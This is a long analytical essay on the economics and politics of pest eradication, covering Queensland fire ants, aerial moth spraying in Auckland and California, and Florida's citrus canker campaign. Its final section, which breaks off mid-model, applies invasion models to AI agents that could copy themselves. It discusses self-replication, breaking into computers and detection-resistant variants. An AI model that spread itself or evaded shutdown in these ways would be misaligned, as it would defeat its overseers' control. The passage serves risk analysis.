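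The 2016 review calculated a benefit-to-cost ratio of 25 to 1. A later government-commissioned analysis made eradication look only marginally worthwhile, partly because it counted just 15 years of benefits. The Australia Institute, a think tank, extended the period to 20 years (*Fire ants economic bite underestimated in government modelling*) and calculated that each dollar spent would return between A$3 and A$9 (*Red imported fire ants*).

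A simple example shows why the period matters so much. Suppose eradication costs A$250 million a year for ten years. If it works, it prevents A$2 billion of damage a year from year 11 onwards. If it fails, it prevents nothing. At a 5% discount rate, the expected benefits per dollar are:

| Years counted | 20% chance of success | 50% chance | Certain success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
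| 20 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 7.9 |

The chance of success matters as much as the period and is harder to estimate, because the present infestation is about 100 times the size of the largest ant infestation anyone had eradicated by 2021.

### What slowing the spread is worth

A failed eradication still has value if it delays the damage, and the example leaves this out, which makes it too pessimistic. With the same figures, the ten-year programme costs about A$1.9 billion in today's money. Postponing the damage by two years would save about A$2.3 billion, so the programme would pay for itself even if it never eradicated the ants. If the damage were only A$500 million a year, the programme would have to delay it by eight years to pay for itself.

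A long campaign therefore needs separate tests for eradication and for slowing the spread. Eradication requires the infestation to keep shrinking, as the University of Melbourne's *How to know if we're winning the war on Australia's fire ant* points out. Queensland's has grown, so the campaign has failed that test so far. To pass the second test, it only has to slow the ants enough to justify the cost, which it has probably done.

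If governments decide that eradication is no longer realistic, they should shift spending toward baiting beyond the edge of the infestation and controlling freight, which do the most to slow the ants' spread. Repeatedly treating the interior matters less, except where it protects people or reduces the number of ants that vehicles could carry out.

However, containment might not cost less each year than eradication. The 2021 review's estimates add up to A$300–600 million or more a year for containment, including work by Queensland agencies and others, compared with A$300–550 million a year for eradication. At a 5% discount rate, the present value of paying for containment forever would be A$6–12 billion. If containment held, it would prevent damage with a present value of about A$25 billion, assuming losses of A$2 billion a year from year 11. If those losses were A$500 million a year, the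 benefit would be about A$6 billion, and containment would barely break even at the lowest cost.

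## Spraying over cities: moth campaigns in Auckland and California

Crews treating fire ants in Queensland have to enter each property, and some landholders refuse them entry. A plane spraying a suburb treats every garden at once, so a resident who objects has to persuade a government or a court to stop the whole operation.

New Zealand sprayed parts of Auckland from the air between January 2002 and May 2004 and eradicated the painted apple moth. California sprayed towns around Monterey Bay against the light brown apple moth on nine days in autumn 2007, then abandoned urban spraying in June 2008. The evidence that the sprays harmed people was weak in both places. New Zealand's programme probably survived because it didn't need a court's approval and because managers could soon show that it was working.

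### The tussock moth precedent

Auckland had already been through one successful spray campaign. In 1996 the white-spotted tussock moth turned up in the city, and the forestry ministry sprayed about 4,000 hectares with Foray 48B, an insecticide whose active ingredient is the bacterium Btk. When a caterpillar eats a sprayed leaf, a protein from the bacterium makes holes in its gut lining, and it stops feeding and starves. Btk also kills the caterpillars of other moths and butterflies.

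Officials didn't expect health worries, though they did spend NZ$20,000 moving ponies that low-flying aircraft might disturb, according to Tyson's *The Painted Apple Moth Eradication Programme (A)* (2006). About 50 people later complained of health problems, and there was some evidence that the spray could worsen existing illnesses. An independent study found only minor, short-term breathing and skin complaints, according to the New Zealand Farm Forestry Association's *Painted apple moth eradication programme gearing up*.

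Biosecurity official Ruth Frampton and two other reviewers criticised the ministry for starting extensive spraying so early. She was in charge of forest biosecurity when the next moth arrived in 1999.

### Auckland's painted apple moth

In April 1999 the owner of an industrial site in the western Auckland suburb of Glendene noticed hairy caterpillars eating her wattle trees. They were painted apple moths, an Australian species whose females can't fly, so the population spread slowly. Some technical advisers recommended aerial spraying that July. The agriculture and forestry ministry instead removed host plants and sprayed from the ground, and by late 2001 the moth had reached several more suburbs.

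The Office of the Auditor-General, in *Response to the Incursion of the Painted Apple Moth*, attributes much of the delay to understaffing and poor relations between Frampton and forestry experts. The ministry turned down a free offer to breed moths for traps and tests, and another offer from the team that had made a synthetic lure for the tussock moth. Refusing the free breeding offer probably did more harm, because the painted apple moth's pheromone proved too unstable for traps and staff had to use live females as bait.

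Helicopters began spraying Foray 48B in January 2002 over 550 hectares of known infestation. Some advisers had thought blanket spraying would be more likely to succeed, and in June caterpillars turned up outside the zone. Ministers considered options ranging from no further control to spraying 35,000 hectares, and in September they approved about NZ$88 million for a bigger programme. According to Vallée's 2023 book *Urban Aerial Pesticide Spraying Campaigns*, which is sharply critical of the government, the sprayed zone grew from 722 hectares in July to 7,980 in October and 10,632 the following January. About 193,000 people lived in the sprayed zone.

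Sources differ on how often Auckland was sprayed. Vallée counts 60 spray days and nearly 40 sprayings for the 13,500 people nearest the centre of the infestation. The New Zealand Farm Forestry Association's *Pests and Diseases of Forestry in New Zealand* (2006) gives a maximum of 69 sprayings for parts of the city. The campaign cost NZ$62–65 million. This was under budget but more than the NZ$47 million of damage that the ministry had predicted in 2000, an estimate it later raised.

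By January 2003 traps were catching only about 1% as many males as a year earlier, and staff began releasing irradiated males as well. Suckling, Barrington and colleagues report in *Eradication of the Australian Painted Apple Moth Teia anartoides in New Zealand* that staff had released about 350,000 by April 2004. The radiation dose was low enough to let some eggs hatch, but the offspring inherited the damage, and in laboratory tests no descendants survived beyond the third generation. A higher dose would have sterilised the males more fully but might have made them worse at competing for females. Even at the lower dose, the irradiated males reached a female in a wind tunnel only two-thirds as often as untreated males.

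Traps often caught more than 100 irradiated males for each wild one, so a wild female would rarely have met a fertile mate. Still, Suckling and colleagues say it is unclear whether the releases made a significant difference. So few wild moths remained that the population might have died out anyway through an Allee effect.

Spraying ended in May 2004. The government declared the moth eradicated in March 2006, after two years without finding a moth linked to the original populations. It based the decision partly on a model of how well the traps worked.

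### California's pheromone spray

Federal scientists confirmed the light brown apple moth, another Australian species, in California in early 2007. The infestation covered an area of roughly 200 by 80 kilometres, more than 100 times the infested area in Auckland. A working group of American, Australian and New Zealand scientists recommended eradication as a long-term goal, using several methods together.

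The state chose a synthetic sex pheromone as its main tool and sprayed it from planes in microscopic capsules. It aimed to disrupt mating until the population died out, which would take several years. Mating disruption works best where moths are scarce, but the state began in Monterey and Santa Cruz counties, where most of the moths had been caught.

In January 2008 the state announced it would resume flights around Monterey Bay in June and extend them to the San Francisco Bay Area in August. It had avoided writing an environmental impact report first by declaring an emergency. According to *Light Brown Apple Moth in California*, legislators introduced bills in February to block the spraying, and in April a judge stopped it in Santa Cruz County until the state had written the report. A judge in Monterey County soon ruled the same way. The governor postponed all flights until at least mid-August.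 On 19 June the state gave up aerial spraying over towns and said it would rely on sterile moths and other methods instead.

### Was the Californian moth new, harmful or removable?

James Carey, the entomologist who had argued that fruit flies were permanently established in California, thought this moth had also been there for decades and had spread too far to eradicate. State officials replied that surveys in 2005 had not caught the moth in areas where it was now common. By March 2008, officials had confirmed 18,111 moths.

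The 2005 surveys are reasonable evidence that the moth was scarcer then, but a survey can miss a sparse population. If the moth arrived after 2005, it must have spread along some 200 kilometres of coast in about two years. People could have carried it that far on nursery plants, but an earlier arrival seems more likely. The size of the infestation mattered more for eradication than its age, and Carey had the stronger case on that point.

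Critics also doubted that the moth would do much harm. Daniel Harder and Jeff Rosendale, two plant specialists from the Santa Cruz area, visited New Zealand, where the moth has lived for over a century. They reported in 2008 that natural enemies kept it in check and that growers treated it as a minor pest. State and federal officials pointed to its very wide range of host plants and to trading partners' restrictions on Californian produce. These restrictions cost growers money even if the caterpillars ate very little.

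Opponents petitioned the US agriculture department to stop classifying the moth as a pest that required action. In 2009 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the department's draft reply. The committee concluded that the department had the authority to regulate the moth, even with limited data, but that its analysis was not sound enough to justify its claims about the moth's likely range and economic damage. The review supported the critics' complaints about the evidence, but it didn't settle whether the moth was harmless or whether eradication could work.

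When California finished its environmental report in 2010, its acting director of pest prevention said the state had no plans to spray from the air, according to Strain (2010). The state also changed its aim from eradication to long-term control. Opponents sued again, and Earthjustice's *Apple Moth Pesticide Program* explains their objection that the state had never analysed the effects of a control programme with no end date. In 2015 an appeal court found the report inadequate because it had not considered control as an alternative to eradication.

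The moth is still in California. Recorded crop damage has been small, and much of the expense for growers has come from inspections and quarantine rules. The original forecasts therefore look too high, although growers' existing treatments for other leaf-eating caterpillars may have limited the damage. The painted apple moth is a minor pest in Australia, so the forecasts for New Zealand may also have been too high, but they can't be checked because the campaign succeeded.

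### What the health complaints show

After the Californian flights, residents reported coughs, sore eyes, headaches and other symptoms. State health agencies collected 643 reports and analysed 463 after removing duplicates and irrelevant entries. *Summary of Symptom Reports in Areas of Aerial Pheromone Application* (2008), from the state's environmental health office, OEHHA, explains why the agencies couldn't link the symptoms to the spray. No medical test can show that the pheromone made someone ill. Fewer than a quarter of the reports gave a date or place of exposure, and fewer than a tenth came from medical providers. Planes had also applied less than an ounce of material per acre, not counting water.

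The symptoms are also common. In an ordinary week, about 150–250 of every 1,000 adult Californians have irritated eyes, wheezing or headaches, while the complaints came to 1.2 per 1,000 people sprayed. If the spray had made another five people per 1,000 ill, these data could not have shown it. The agencies were right that they had found no link, but this is only weak evidence that the spray was harmless. Seven of the doctors' reports described worsening asthma, which deserved a closer look.

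The state published much of its safety evidence late. Its agencies issued a joint statement on toxicity on 31 October 2007, after planes had sprayed the Monterey Peninsula twice. They said that a high enough dose of the product could irritate the eyes, skin or lungs, but that people's exposure was probably too low to cause this. OEHHA's *A Review of Acute Toxicity Studies Results* (2008), which covers tests of the pheromone and four products, came out in November, months after the state had dropped urban spraying.

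Auckland residents could use a free medical service and a telephone line. According to Vallée, about 3,800 people, or nearly 2% of those exposed, sought medical help. This rate was much higher than California's, but Auckland's campaign lasted over two years and people there had an obvious place to go. Brown notes in *What to make of the spray* that a peer-reviewed study for the Auckland District Health Board found no significant health effects from Foray 48B. Scoop's *Health effects of spraying carefully considered* reports that in 2006 the health ministry also found little or no epidemiological evidence of harm.

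In 2007, Mel Smith, the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, estimated that the spraying had affected 3,000 to 4,000 people in West Auckland and Hamilton. In Hamilton, the government had sprayed another 24,000 people to eradicate a different moth. Smith's *Report on complaints arising from aerial spraying* says officials should have accepted from the start that some residents would need medical care or have to leave the area during spraying. He didn't rule on whether Cabinet should have authorised the spraying, because that was outside his powers.

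The two positions are compatible, because a spray can aggravate asthma or allergies in a small minority without changing the average health of a city. Researchers could have tested this in Auckland by comparing illness rates between people who went through nearly 40 sprayings and people who went through only a few, although those who knew they had been sprayed often might also have reported more symptoms. Smith recommended research on heavier exposure and on long-term effects. The Office of the Ombudsman's *Ministry of Agriculture’s aerial spray programme had unreasonable impact on population* records that the agriculture ministry refused to do either.

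### Acceptance and protest

In August and September 2001, before the flights, interviewers working for the ministry telephoned 600 residents of infested suburbs. Scoop's *Most Residents Pro-Painted Apple Moth Eradication* (2001) reports that 70% agreed with aerial spraying "in very selected areas", 19% were neutral and 11% disagreed. In November 2002, 70% of 300 adults in the spray zone agreed that the aerial operation was necessary despite the inconvenience, according to the New Zealand Farm Forestry Association's *Pests and Diseases of Forestry in New Zealand*. Vallée reports that 67% supported the spraying and 13% opposed it ten months after it began.

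Support therefore held up well through the first ten months, but most of the repeated large-scale spraying came later. The people who answered in 2001 also hadn't agreed to a zone of more than 10,000 hectares. Vallée argues that the government kept support partly by expanding the operation in small steps. This may not have been a tactic, since searchers kept finding caterpillars outside the zone, but it could still have helped maintain support.

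If 13% of everyone in the final zone objected, that was about 25,000 residents. Opponents marched, lobbied and ran their own inquiry in March 2006, with help from the local council. Scoop's *Report of the People’s Inquiry released* (2007) says that most of the testimony concerned how agencies had treated people who asked for help. Witnesses volunteered, so their testimony can't show how common illness was, but it is good evidence of what made people angry. Smith also found mistrust of the agencies and a significant lack of public support.

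### Why one programme continued

The most important difference was probably legal. New Zealand's Biosecurity Act gave technical officers wide powers, and ministers could exempt an eradication from parts of other laws. The ministry still needed approval for the spray and had to deal with local limits on noise and low flying, but Cabinet made the main decision. In California, anyone who could show that the state had wrongly skipped an environmental review could ask a judge to stop the flights. Smith later recommended giving New Zealand's Environment Court a role in reviewing spray programmes. The NZ Herald reported that the biosecurity minister called this unworkable.

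Auckland's managers also had a better chance of success. Their insecticide had already eradicated a related moth from the same city. The moth they were now targeting had flightless females and occupied a fairly small area, and catches fell about 100-fold within a year. California asked residents to accept several years of spraying with a method that had no comparable record against such a large infestation. A judge or governor could therefore stop the flights without appearing to give up a likely success.

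Disclosing the ingredients doesn't explain the different outcomes. New Zealand's government withheld the full recipe of Foray 48B as a trade secret. The Office of the Ombudsman upheld that decision in *Request for ingredients of Foray 48B*, though it called the public interest "finely balanced". Smith later said the government should have published the ingredients. California published its spray's ingredients before the Santa Cruz flights, and opposition still grew. Secrecy still does harm, because people with allergies can't tell whether they need to leave and everyone else has a reason to suspect the spray is harmful.

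Consultation came late in both places. In February 2001, advisers recommended preparing for aerial spraying in Auckland, but the community advisory group first met in September, two months before spraying was due to start. The ministry could have used those seven months to consult without delaying the spraying.

### The cost of consulting and the cost of a court order

Consultation sometimes gives the pest time to spread. If the infested area doubles every year, six months of consultation adds about 34% to the cost of eradication, as would six months of funding talks. A court order that stops work for two years more than triples the cost. Consultation that removes the risk of such an order is worth the delay if the risk exceeds about 15%. If consultation only reduces the risk from 30% to 10%, the expected cost is about the same with or without it.

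These figures understate the cost of a court order because they leave out money already spent and assume that the campaign eventually resumes, which it never did in California. But six months can be enough for a fast-spreading pest to get beyond control, and consultation may not prevent a lawsuit. Agencies can avoid much of this dilemma by writing a general environmental review and publishing safety data on likely sprays before any pest arrives.

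British Columbia has sprayed Btk against spongy moths for over 20 years with little public opposition. The New Zealand Forest Owners Association's *Obtaining social licence to operate* (2017) reports that provincial officials spend at least a third of their budget on communication. Staff visit homes in the spray zone up to three times, and residents can question officials and health professionals at open meetings. But the province usually sprays only three times over a few weeks, which is much easier to accept than Auckland's dozens of sprayings. It also changed the law to bar appeals against spray permits on health grounds, so the lack of successful challenges doesn't prove consent.

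The forest owners feared that New Zealand's government had lost public permission to spray insecticide in cities, and the argument continues. In April 2026 People's Inquiry's *Deny, Downplay & Cover-Up* (2026) announced a new review by Hana Blackmore, who had convened the 2006 inquiry. It accuses the government of burying evidence of harm and warns that officials and industry want to spray people again. Whether or not the accusation is true, a ministry that needs to spray Auckland again will have to respond to it while a new moth is spreading.

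## Abandoning a campaign: citrus canker in Florida

Florida started cutting down citrus trees around Miami in 1995 to eradicate citrus canker, a bacterial disease. Over the next ten years crews destroyed about 16.5 million trees, many of which looked healthy. In January 2006, after hurricanes over two seasons had spread the bacteria through the state's main citrus-growing areas, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) decided that eradication was no longer possible and stopped paying for it.

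State officials blamed the hurricanes and years of lawsuits by homeowners for the campaign's failure. Both set it back considerably, but canker had already spread far before anyone sued, and a hurricane was always likely to hit Florida during a campaign due to last until 2008.

### How canker spreads

Canker causes lesions on the leaves, stems and fruit of citrus trees. The fruit is safe to eat, but it is blemished and drops early, and canker-free places restrict imports. According to *Canine Olfactory Detection of a Non-Systemic Phytobacterial Citrus Pathogen of International Quarantine*, bacteria start to ooze from a lesion one to five minutes after it gets wet, and most come out in the first hour or two of rain. They enter new trees through pores and wounds. *Mechanistic insights into host adaptation, virulence and epidemiology of the phytopathogen Xanthomonas* cites laboratory tests in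 which stronger wind carried the bacteria farther. People also spread canker on equipment and plants.

In *Haire v. Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services*, the state supreme court's ruling on the campaign, Pariente (2004) writes that symptoms can appear 7 to 14 days after infection but are easiest to see after about 107 days. An infected tree can therefore pass an inspection and then infect others. Stem lesions can still release bacteria after eight to ten years.

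### From 125 feet to 1,900 feet

Canker turned up near Miami International Airport in September 1995. The first surveys found many infected trees across about 50 square miles, according to the Florida Senate's *Interim Mandatory Review, Citrus Canker Exposed Trees, Section 581.184(1)(b), Florida Statutes* (2004). No treatment cures the disease, so crews felled infected trees. They also felled "exposed" trees, meaning any citrus within 125 feet of an infected tree, because some would have infections that were not yet visible. The distance came from research in Argentina in the 1960s, which did not cover how canker spreads in a city.

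The disease kept spreading. In March 1998 the state stopped felling exposed trees while Timothy Gottwald, a USDA plant pathologist, led a study of how far the bacteria travelled. His team followed more than 19,000 trees at four sites in South Florida and calculated the distance from each newly diseased tree to those already diseased. The maximum distances ranged from 12 to 3,474 metres, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 3* (2004).

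About twenty scientists, regulators and growers met in Orlando to choose a new radius. They settled on 1,900 feet (579 metres), which they expected to include about 95% of the trees infected within 30 days. A state task force unanimously recommended the radius in March 1999, and the state adopted it in early 2000. *The citrus canker epidemic in Florida* (Gottwald, Hughes and colleagues, 2001) sets out the scientific basis for the policy.

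| Radius | Area of the circle | Share of new infections inside |
|---|---|---|
| 125 feet | 1.1 acres | 30–41% |
| 1,900 feet | 260 acres | About 95% |

The new radius was 15.2 times as long as the old one, so the circle covered about 230 times the area but only two to three times as many of the new infections. In Palm Bay, crews destroyed 985 trees on 308 properties because of four infected trees on two adjacent properties.

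The extra infections could still decide whether eradication succeeds. Suppose each infected tree infects an average of R others before crews find it and clear the circle around it. The outbreak shrinks if fewer than one of those R trees lies outside the circle. With a radius of 1,900 feet, 5% escape, so R only has to be below 20, but with a radius of 125 feet, 59–70% escape, so R has to be below about 1.4 to 1.7.

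Gottwald's measurements were somewhat uncertain because nobody could observe which tree had infected which. An undiscovered infected tree nearby could have made the bacteria seem to travel farther than they did. The 30-day period was also much shorter than the 107 days that symptoms can take to become most visible, so a radius of 1,900 feet may have been too small when crews found an infection late. The state planned to survey outside the circle to find any infections that had spread beyond it.

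Nobody could compare different felling rules on real groves. *Optimal strategies for the eradication of asiatic citrus canker in heterogeneous host* (2009) later used simulations to look for the best strategy in landscapes like those of Florida and Texas.

### The lawsuits

Homeowners started suing in October 2000. They objected to searches of their gardens, to the felling of healthy trees, and to the compensation, which was $100 a tree and later $55. Some homeowners got a gift card for the first tree instead.

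Court challenges restricted the felling of exposed trees in South Florida from November 2000. In 2002 the legislature wrote the 1,900-foot radius into law and allowed a single search warrant to cover a whole county. A trial judge blocked the law after a ten-day hearing, partly because he found Gottwald's science unsound. An appeal court reversed most of that decision in January 2003, but felling of exposed trees stopped again in Broward, Miami-Dade and Palm Beach counties from August 2003 until February 2004. These dates, from the Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services' *Comprehensive Report on Citrus Canker in Florida* (2012), imply that the courts restricted felling for up to 32 of the 39 months between November 2000 and February 2004.

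On 12 February 2004 the state supreme court unanimously upheld the felling law. Because the state was paying compensation, the law only had to be reasonably related to its purpose. If the state had paid nothing, it would have had to show that the destruction was strictly necessary. The court left it to the legislature to weigh the conflicting evidence on the radius, so the ruling doesn't show that 1,900 feet was the right distance.

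The court also ruled that the fixed payments were only a minimum and that judges and juries would decide what the trees were worth. County-wide warrants remained unconstitutional, but one warrant could cover several properties if officials described each one and showed probable cause to search it. In May the governor signed the Florida Senate's *SB 2484* (2004), which created a special warrant for agricultural inspections.

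By then crews had felled more than 635,000 garden trees, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In Florida, a bitter fight over cutting down orange trees*, and officials planned to quickly fell as many as 200,000 more. Many of those were probably still standing because of the court orders.

### The hurricanes and the decision to stop

USDA's *Johanns Announces an Additional $53.75 Million to Eradicate Citrus Canker* (2005) describes "significant headway" by August 2004. The state had lifted several quarantines and reduced the one around Arcadia, in the southwestern citrus area, from 62 square miles to 16, but crews were still finding infected groves that month.

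The 2004 hurricanes then spread the disease far beyond South Florida. In October inspectors found 11,000 infected trees in one Charlotte County orange grove, and the state attributed the infection to Hurricane Charley. The National Academies' *Strategic Planning for the Florida Citrus Industry* (2010) reports that disease spread by the storms affected 80,000 acres of commercial citrus. Crews removed 120,000 trees a week, but the trees on 32,000 of those acres were still standing when Hurricane Wilma struck in October 2005.

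Officials estimated that after Wilma the 1,900-foot rule would require them to destroy the citrus trees on another 168,000 to 220,000 acres. They based this on how far the storms could have carried the bacteria, because it was too soon for many new infections to show. Most of the trees on that land would probably have been healthy. The rule condemned 260 acres around each infected tree, so 650 to 850 widely spaced infections would have been enough to condemn the whole area.

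Commercial groves in the campaign averaged about 129 trees an acre. At 120,000 trees a week, clearing the old backlog and the new area would have taken four to five years, including more hurricane seasons. State officials estimated the cost at $1.7 billion.

On 10 January 2006 USDA concluded that eradication was, in its later words, "no longer scientifically sound or logistically possible" (USDA, 2006), and the felling stopped. *Storms spread disease too far, state concludes* (Long, Caputo and Driscoll, 2006) reports that the state agreed it could not eradicate canker without destroying the citrus industry. That August, *Citrus Canker; Quarantine of the State of Florida* (Federal Register, 2006) put the whole state under quarantine. According to *USDA abandons canker plan* (The Produce News), the new aim was to keep bacteria scarce enough for growers to stay in production and to protect clean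 groves.

### What the campaign cost

The state counts 11.3 million trees destroyed in groves, 4.3 million in nurseries and 850,643 in gardens. In Broward County, 76% of the garden trees cut down had no visible infection.

USDA put federal funding at $378.6 million for eradication and about $336 million for compensation, roughly $715 million in total. The total excludes state spending and later court awards.

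*Lopez-Brignoni v. Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services* (Lindsey, 2020) summarises the five main class actions over healthy garden trees. The state lost the first four.

| County | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Broward | $11.5 million verdict in 2008; appeal court upheld the judgment in 2010 |
| Palm Beach | Appeal court reversed a $19.2 million award in 2012, then upheld $23.6 million after a retrial |
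| Lee | $13.6 million in 2014; appeal court ordered payment in 2019 |
| Orange | $42 million, including interest and fees, in early 2022 |
| Miami-Dade | State won at trial in 2017 and lost on appeal in 2020 |

The Miami-Dade case, the largest, covers 97,302 homeowners. It was still pending in June 2022, according to WLRN (2022).

Juries valued similar trees very differently. The Lee award comes to about $400 a tree. The Broward verdict gave homeowners about $34 a tree beyond what the state had already paid, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Florida to pay $11.5 million for cutting citrus trees*. The Broward judge had let the state argue that the healthy trees would have caught canker anyway.

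The state also owed more because it paid late. Schneider reports in *Owners to get $42 million for citrus trees Florida destroyed* that healthy trees in Orange County were valued at $344 each in a 2014 trial, and that interest and fees had since doubled the payment to about $700. In Lee County, the state argued that it couldn't pay until the legislature approved the money. Cooper (2019) reports that the appeal court rejected this argument because the state constitution requires full compensation when the government takes property.

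Even so, the four awards total only about $91 million, whereas lawyers for the homeowners suggested in 2004 that the final bill could exceed $1 billion. Paying owners a few hundred dollars a tree at the start would have cost little compared with the rest of the campaign and might have reduced the resistance, although some owners simply wanted to keep their trees.

### Why the campaign failed

Canker's early spread came before the lawsuits, so they can't explain it. By December 1999, ten months before the first suit, the disease had spread from about 50 square miles to over 400. It had also reached commercial groves in Collier and Hendry counties, across the Everglades, apparently carried by harvesting crews from Miami-Dade.

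The lawsuits delayed the campaign when it finally had a felling radius that might work. In June 2004 University of Florida economists based their cost estimates on finishing in 2008. Subtracting all 32 months of restricted felling moves that date to 2005 at the earliest, after the first hurricanes. This calculation slightly understates the effect of the delay, because faster felling would also have left fewer infected trees to spread the disease. Without the court orders, the campaign might have finished before the storms, but only if almost everything else had gone well.

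The hurricanes that ended the campaign were a foreseeable risk. Even if a storm bad enough to scatter canker across the groves had a 10% chance of striking each year, an eight-year campaign, from 2000 to 2008, would have a 57% chance of facing at least one.

Even before the storms, some people thought eradication was infeasible. Florida Trend reports that Gottwald himself came to believe canker was too widespread to wipe out and told the citrus industry, which obtained $175 million in government money to try anyway. EPPO, the European plant protection organisation, describes a continuing debate over whether eradication was feasible in its summary of the 2001 paper. Crews did clear some isolated groves well enough for the state to lift quarantines, but it was harder to clear hundreds of square miles of gardens before they reinfected the groves.

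The most important cause was probably the size of the outbreak by 2000. The infested area was already large when officials found it, and for more than four years afterward they either felled exposed trees within too small a radius or did not fell them. As a result, the campaign lasted long enough to face both court challenges and hurricanes.

### Earlier campaigns against canker

Florida had eradicated canker before, after an outbreak that began around 1910. That outbreak reached six other Gulf states and 26 Florida counties, compared with 24 counties in the later one. Miami New Times' *Anatomy of a Quarantine* reports that the state spent $6.5 million, burned infected trees and pruned leaves from trees within 50 feet. Groves were smaller and more scattered then, which probably helped. The state dates eradication to 1933, so even this successful campaign took about two decades.

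A second outbreak, found in 1986, seemed to end more quickly than the first. Inspectors last found it in 1992, and officials declared it eradicated in 1994. But a closely related strain turned up in 1997, which suggests that some of the earlier infection had survived unnoticed. The strain in Miami was genetically distinct and had arrived separately.

Results in other countries are also mixed. *Phylogenomic analysis of 343 Xanthomonas citri pv. citri strains unravels introduction history* counts Australia and South Africa as successes. *Loop-Mediated Isothermal Amplification Assay for the Detection of Citrus Canker Causing Bacterial* counts Australia as a failure because canker reappeared there in 1991 and 2004. Both could be right, since a country can eradicate one outbreak and later import another. Brazil spent about $116 million over ten years removing infected trees and still has the disease.

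### Was it worth trying?

The University of Florida's *New UF/IFAS study says benefits of state citrus canker eradication program outweigh costs* (2005) supported the campaign, but its cost estimates predated the hurricanes. A growers' association estimated that living with canker would cost the industry $342 million a year. At that rate, the federal spending would have paid for itself by delaying statewide canker a little over two years. It may well have achieved that delay, since the disease stayed mostly in South Florida until the 2004 storms. But the estimate came from an industry that wanted the campaign, and this comparison leaves out state spending and the value of the healthy trees that crews destroyed.

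Stopping in 2006 is easier to defend. The money already spent could not be recovered, so the choice was whether to spend another $1.7 billion. At a 5% discount rate, avoiding a cost of $342 million a year forever is worth about $6.8 billion, so continuing was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 25%. With four to five years of felling ahead and the bacteria still spreading, the chance was probably lower. Counting the lost fruit from some 200,000 acres of groves would raise the required chance.

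Another disease, citrus greening, would have removed much of the benefit of eradicating canker anyway. An insect spreads greening, which turned up in Florida in 2005. Shanes (2026), in *UF researchers develop new tree to combat citrus greening disease*, reports that the state's citrus production has fallen by almost 95% since then. If the yearly cost of canker fell steadily with production over those two decades, eradicating it in 2006 would have been worth about $2.6 billion rather than $6.8 billion, and continuing would have needed a 65% chance of success to be worthwhile. Officials couldn't have known in January 2006 how much damage greening would do.

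## Applying the curve to AI systems that could sustain and spread themselves

Most harms from AI are easier to stop than citrus canker, which kept spreading after Florida stopped cutting down citrus trees in 2006. If a bank's lending software discriminates or a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the company running it can switch it off. The invasion curve isn't useful in such cases, even if the product has millions of users and its adoption follows an S shape.

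The comparison fits harms that would continue after whoever started them stopped. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, might obtain computing power and use it to start more agents. A developer might release a model's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it, and be unable to recall the copies. Agents that read one another's work might also copy bad behavior and pass it on.

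Agents that start other agents would most closely resemble a breeding population. Released weights can last indefinitely, but they spread only when a person or an agent copies them. A bad habit can spread only among agents that somebody is already running.

Stone and Stone, in *Python Hunting*, compare abandoned robots to the Burmese pythons that pet owners released in Florida. In both cases there may be nobody to sue, so they suggest licences, identity tags, penalties for release and bounties. These ideas could help with liability, but abandoned delivery robots don't reproduce, so the invasion curve doesn't apply to them.

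Some researchers object to comparing AI systems to invasive species at all. Bryson (2025), in *Engineering and Responsibility*, dislikes biological metaphors for engineered systems because engineers are responsible for what they build in a way that nobody is for natural evolution. This is a good reason not to treat an AI escape as a natural disaster, but it doesn't rule out population models, since people also caused most of the invasions in the earlier sections.

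### Domesticated or feral

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned in the journal PNAS about "evolvable AI", systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose which systems to copy, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which systems copy themselves in the open and human control erodes.

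They argue that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose 10 of 10,000 rogue programs carry a change that makes them hard to find. Each sweep removes 99% of the ordinary programs but only 20% of the altered ones. After two sweeps, about seven programs remain, six of them altered. The defenders have removed 99.9% of the population, but their method will work poorly on most of the rest.

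Breeding might not keep AI safe either. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might make them harder to control, unlike the traits farmers have bred for in animals. The three researchers also expect AI to evolve faster than organisms do, because a system could pass on what it had learned and improve its own design. Their main recommendation is that people keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

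The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in PNAS in July that AI is domesticated, not feral. He makes the case at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* Even in experiments where AI agents rewrite their own code, people set the tests that determine which versions survive. He argues that having many developers and users with different aims doesn't change this, since thousands of farmers and dog owners also bred plants and animals without central control. He also points out that chess programs became far better than any human player without becoming harder to control, but that example is weak because a chess program can only play chess.

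Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeders can test only how a complex system behaves, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by breaking into other computers. In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects to their appeal to the precautionary principle because banning a technology also has downsides, but he supports their proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

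The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how close the danger is. *The Selfish Machine*, an earlier paper by Boudry and Simon Friederich, accepted that superintelligent AIs that went feral could be a grave danger. Domestication is also reversible. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have returned to the wild, notes that domestication can leave organisms poorly suited to life in the wild, but that some still survive there.

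Evolution also matters less to the invasion curve than this debate suggests, because an invader only has to reproduce faster than it dies. *Caulerpa* spread through the Mediterranean as fragments of what was apparently a single strain. Boudry's argument gives some reason to doubt that today's systems would try to spread for their own sake, but an agent might start copies of itself because they help with its task or because a criminal told it to.

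### How many agents would be enough

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models a population of N active agents that try to gain access to computers and start more agents there. Each attempt takes an average time τ. If an attempt succeeds, the population gains κ new agents for each existing one. Over the same period, it loses a fraction μ of its agents because defenders shut them down or they run out of computing budget.

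Suppose first that every agent works alone and succeeds with probability q. The population then changes at this rate:

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The population grows only if q exceeds μ/κ. Ten times as many agents have ten times as many gains and losses, so the population's size doesn't affect whether it grows.

If the agents collaborate, they can divide up the search for a way in and share what they find. Their chance of success, p(N), then rises with their number:

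τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

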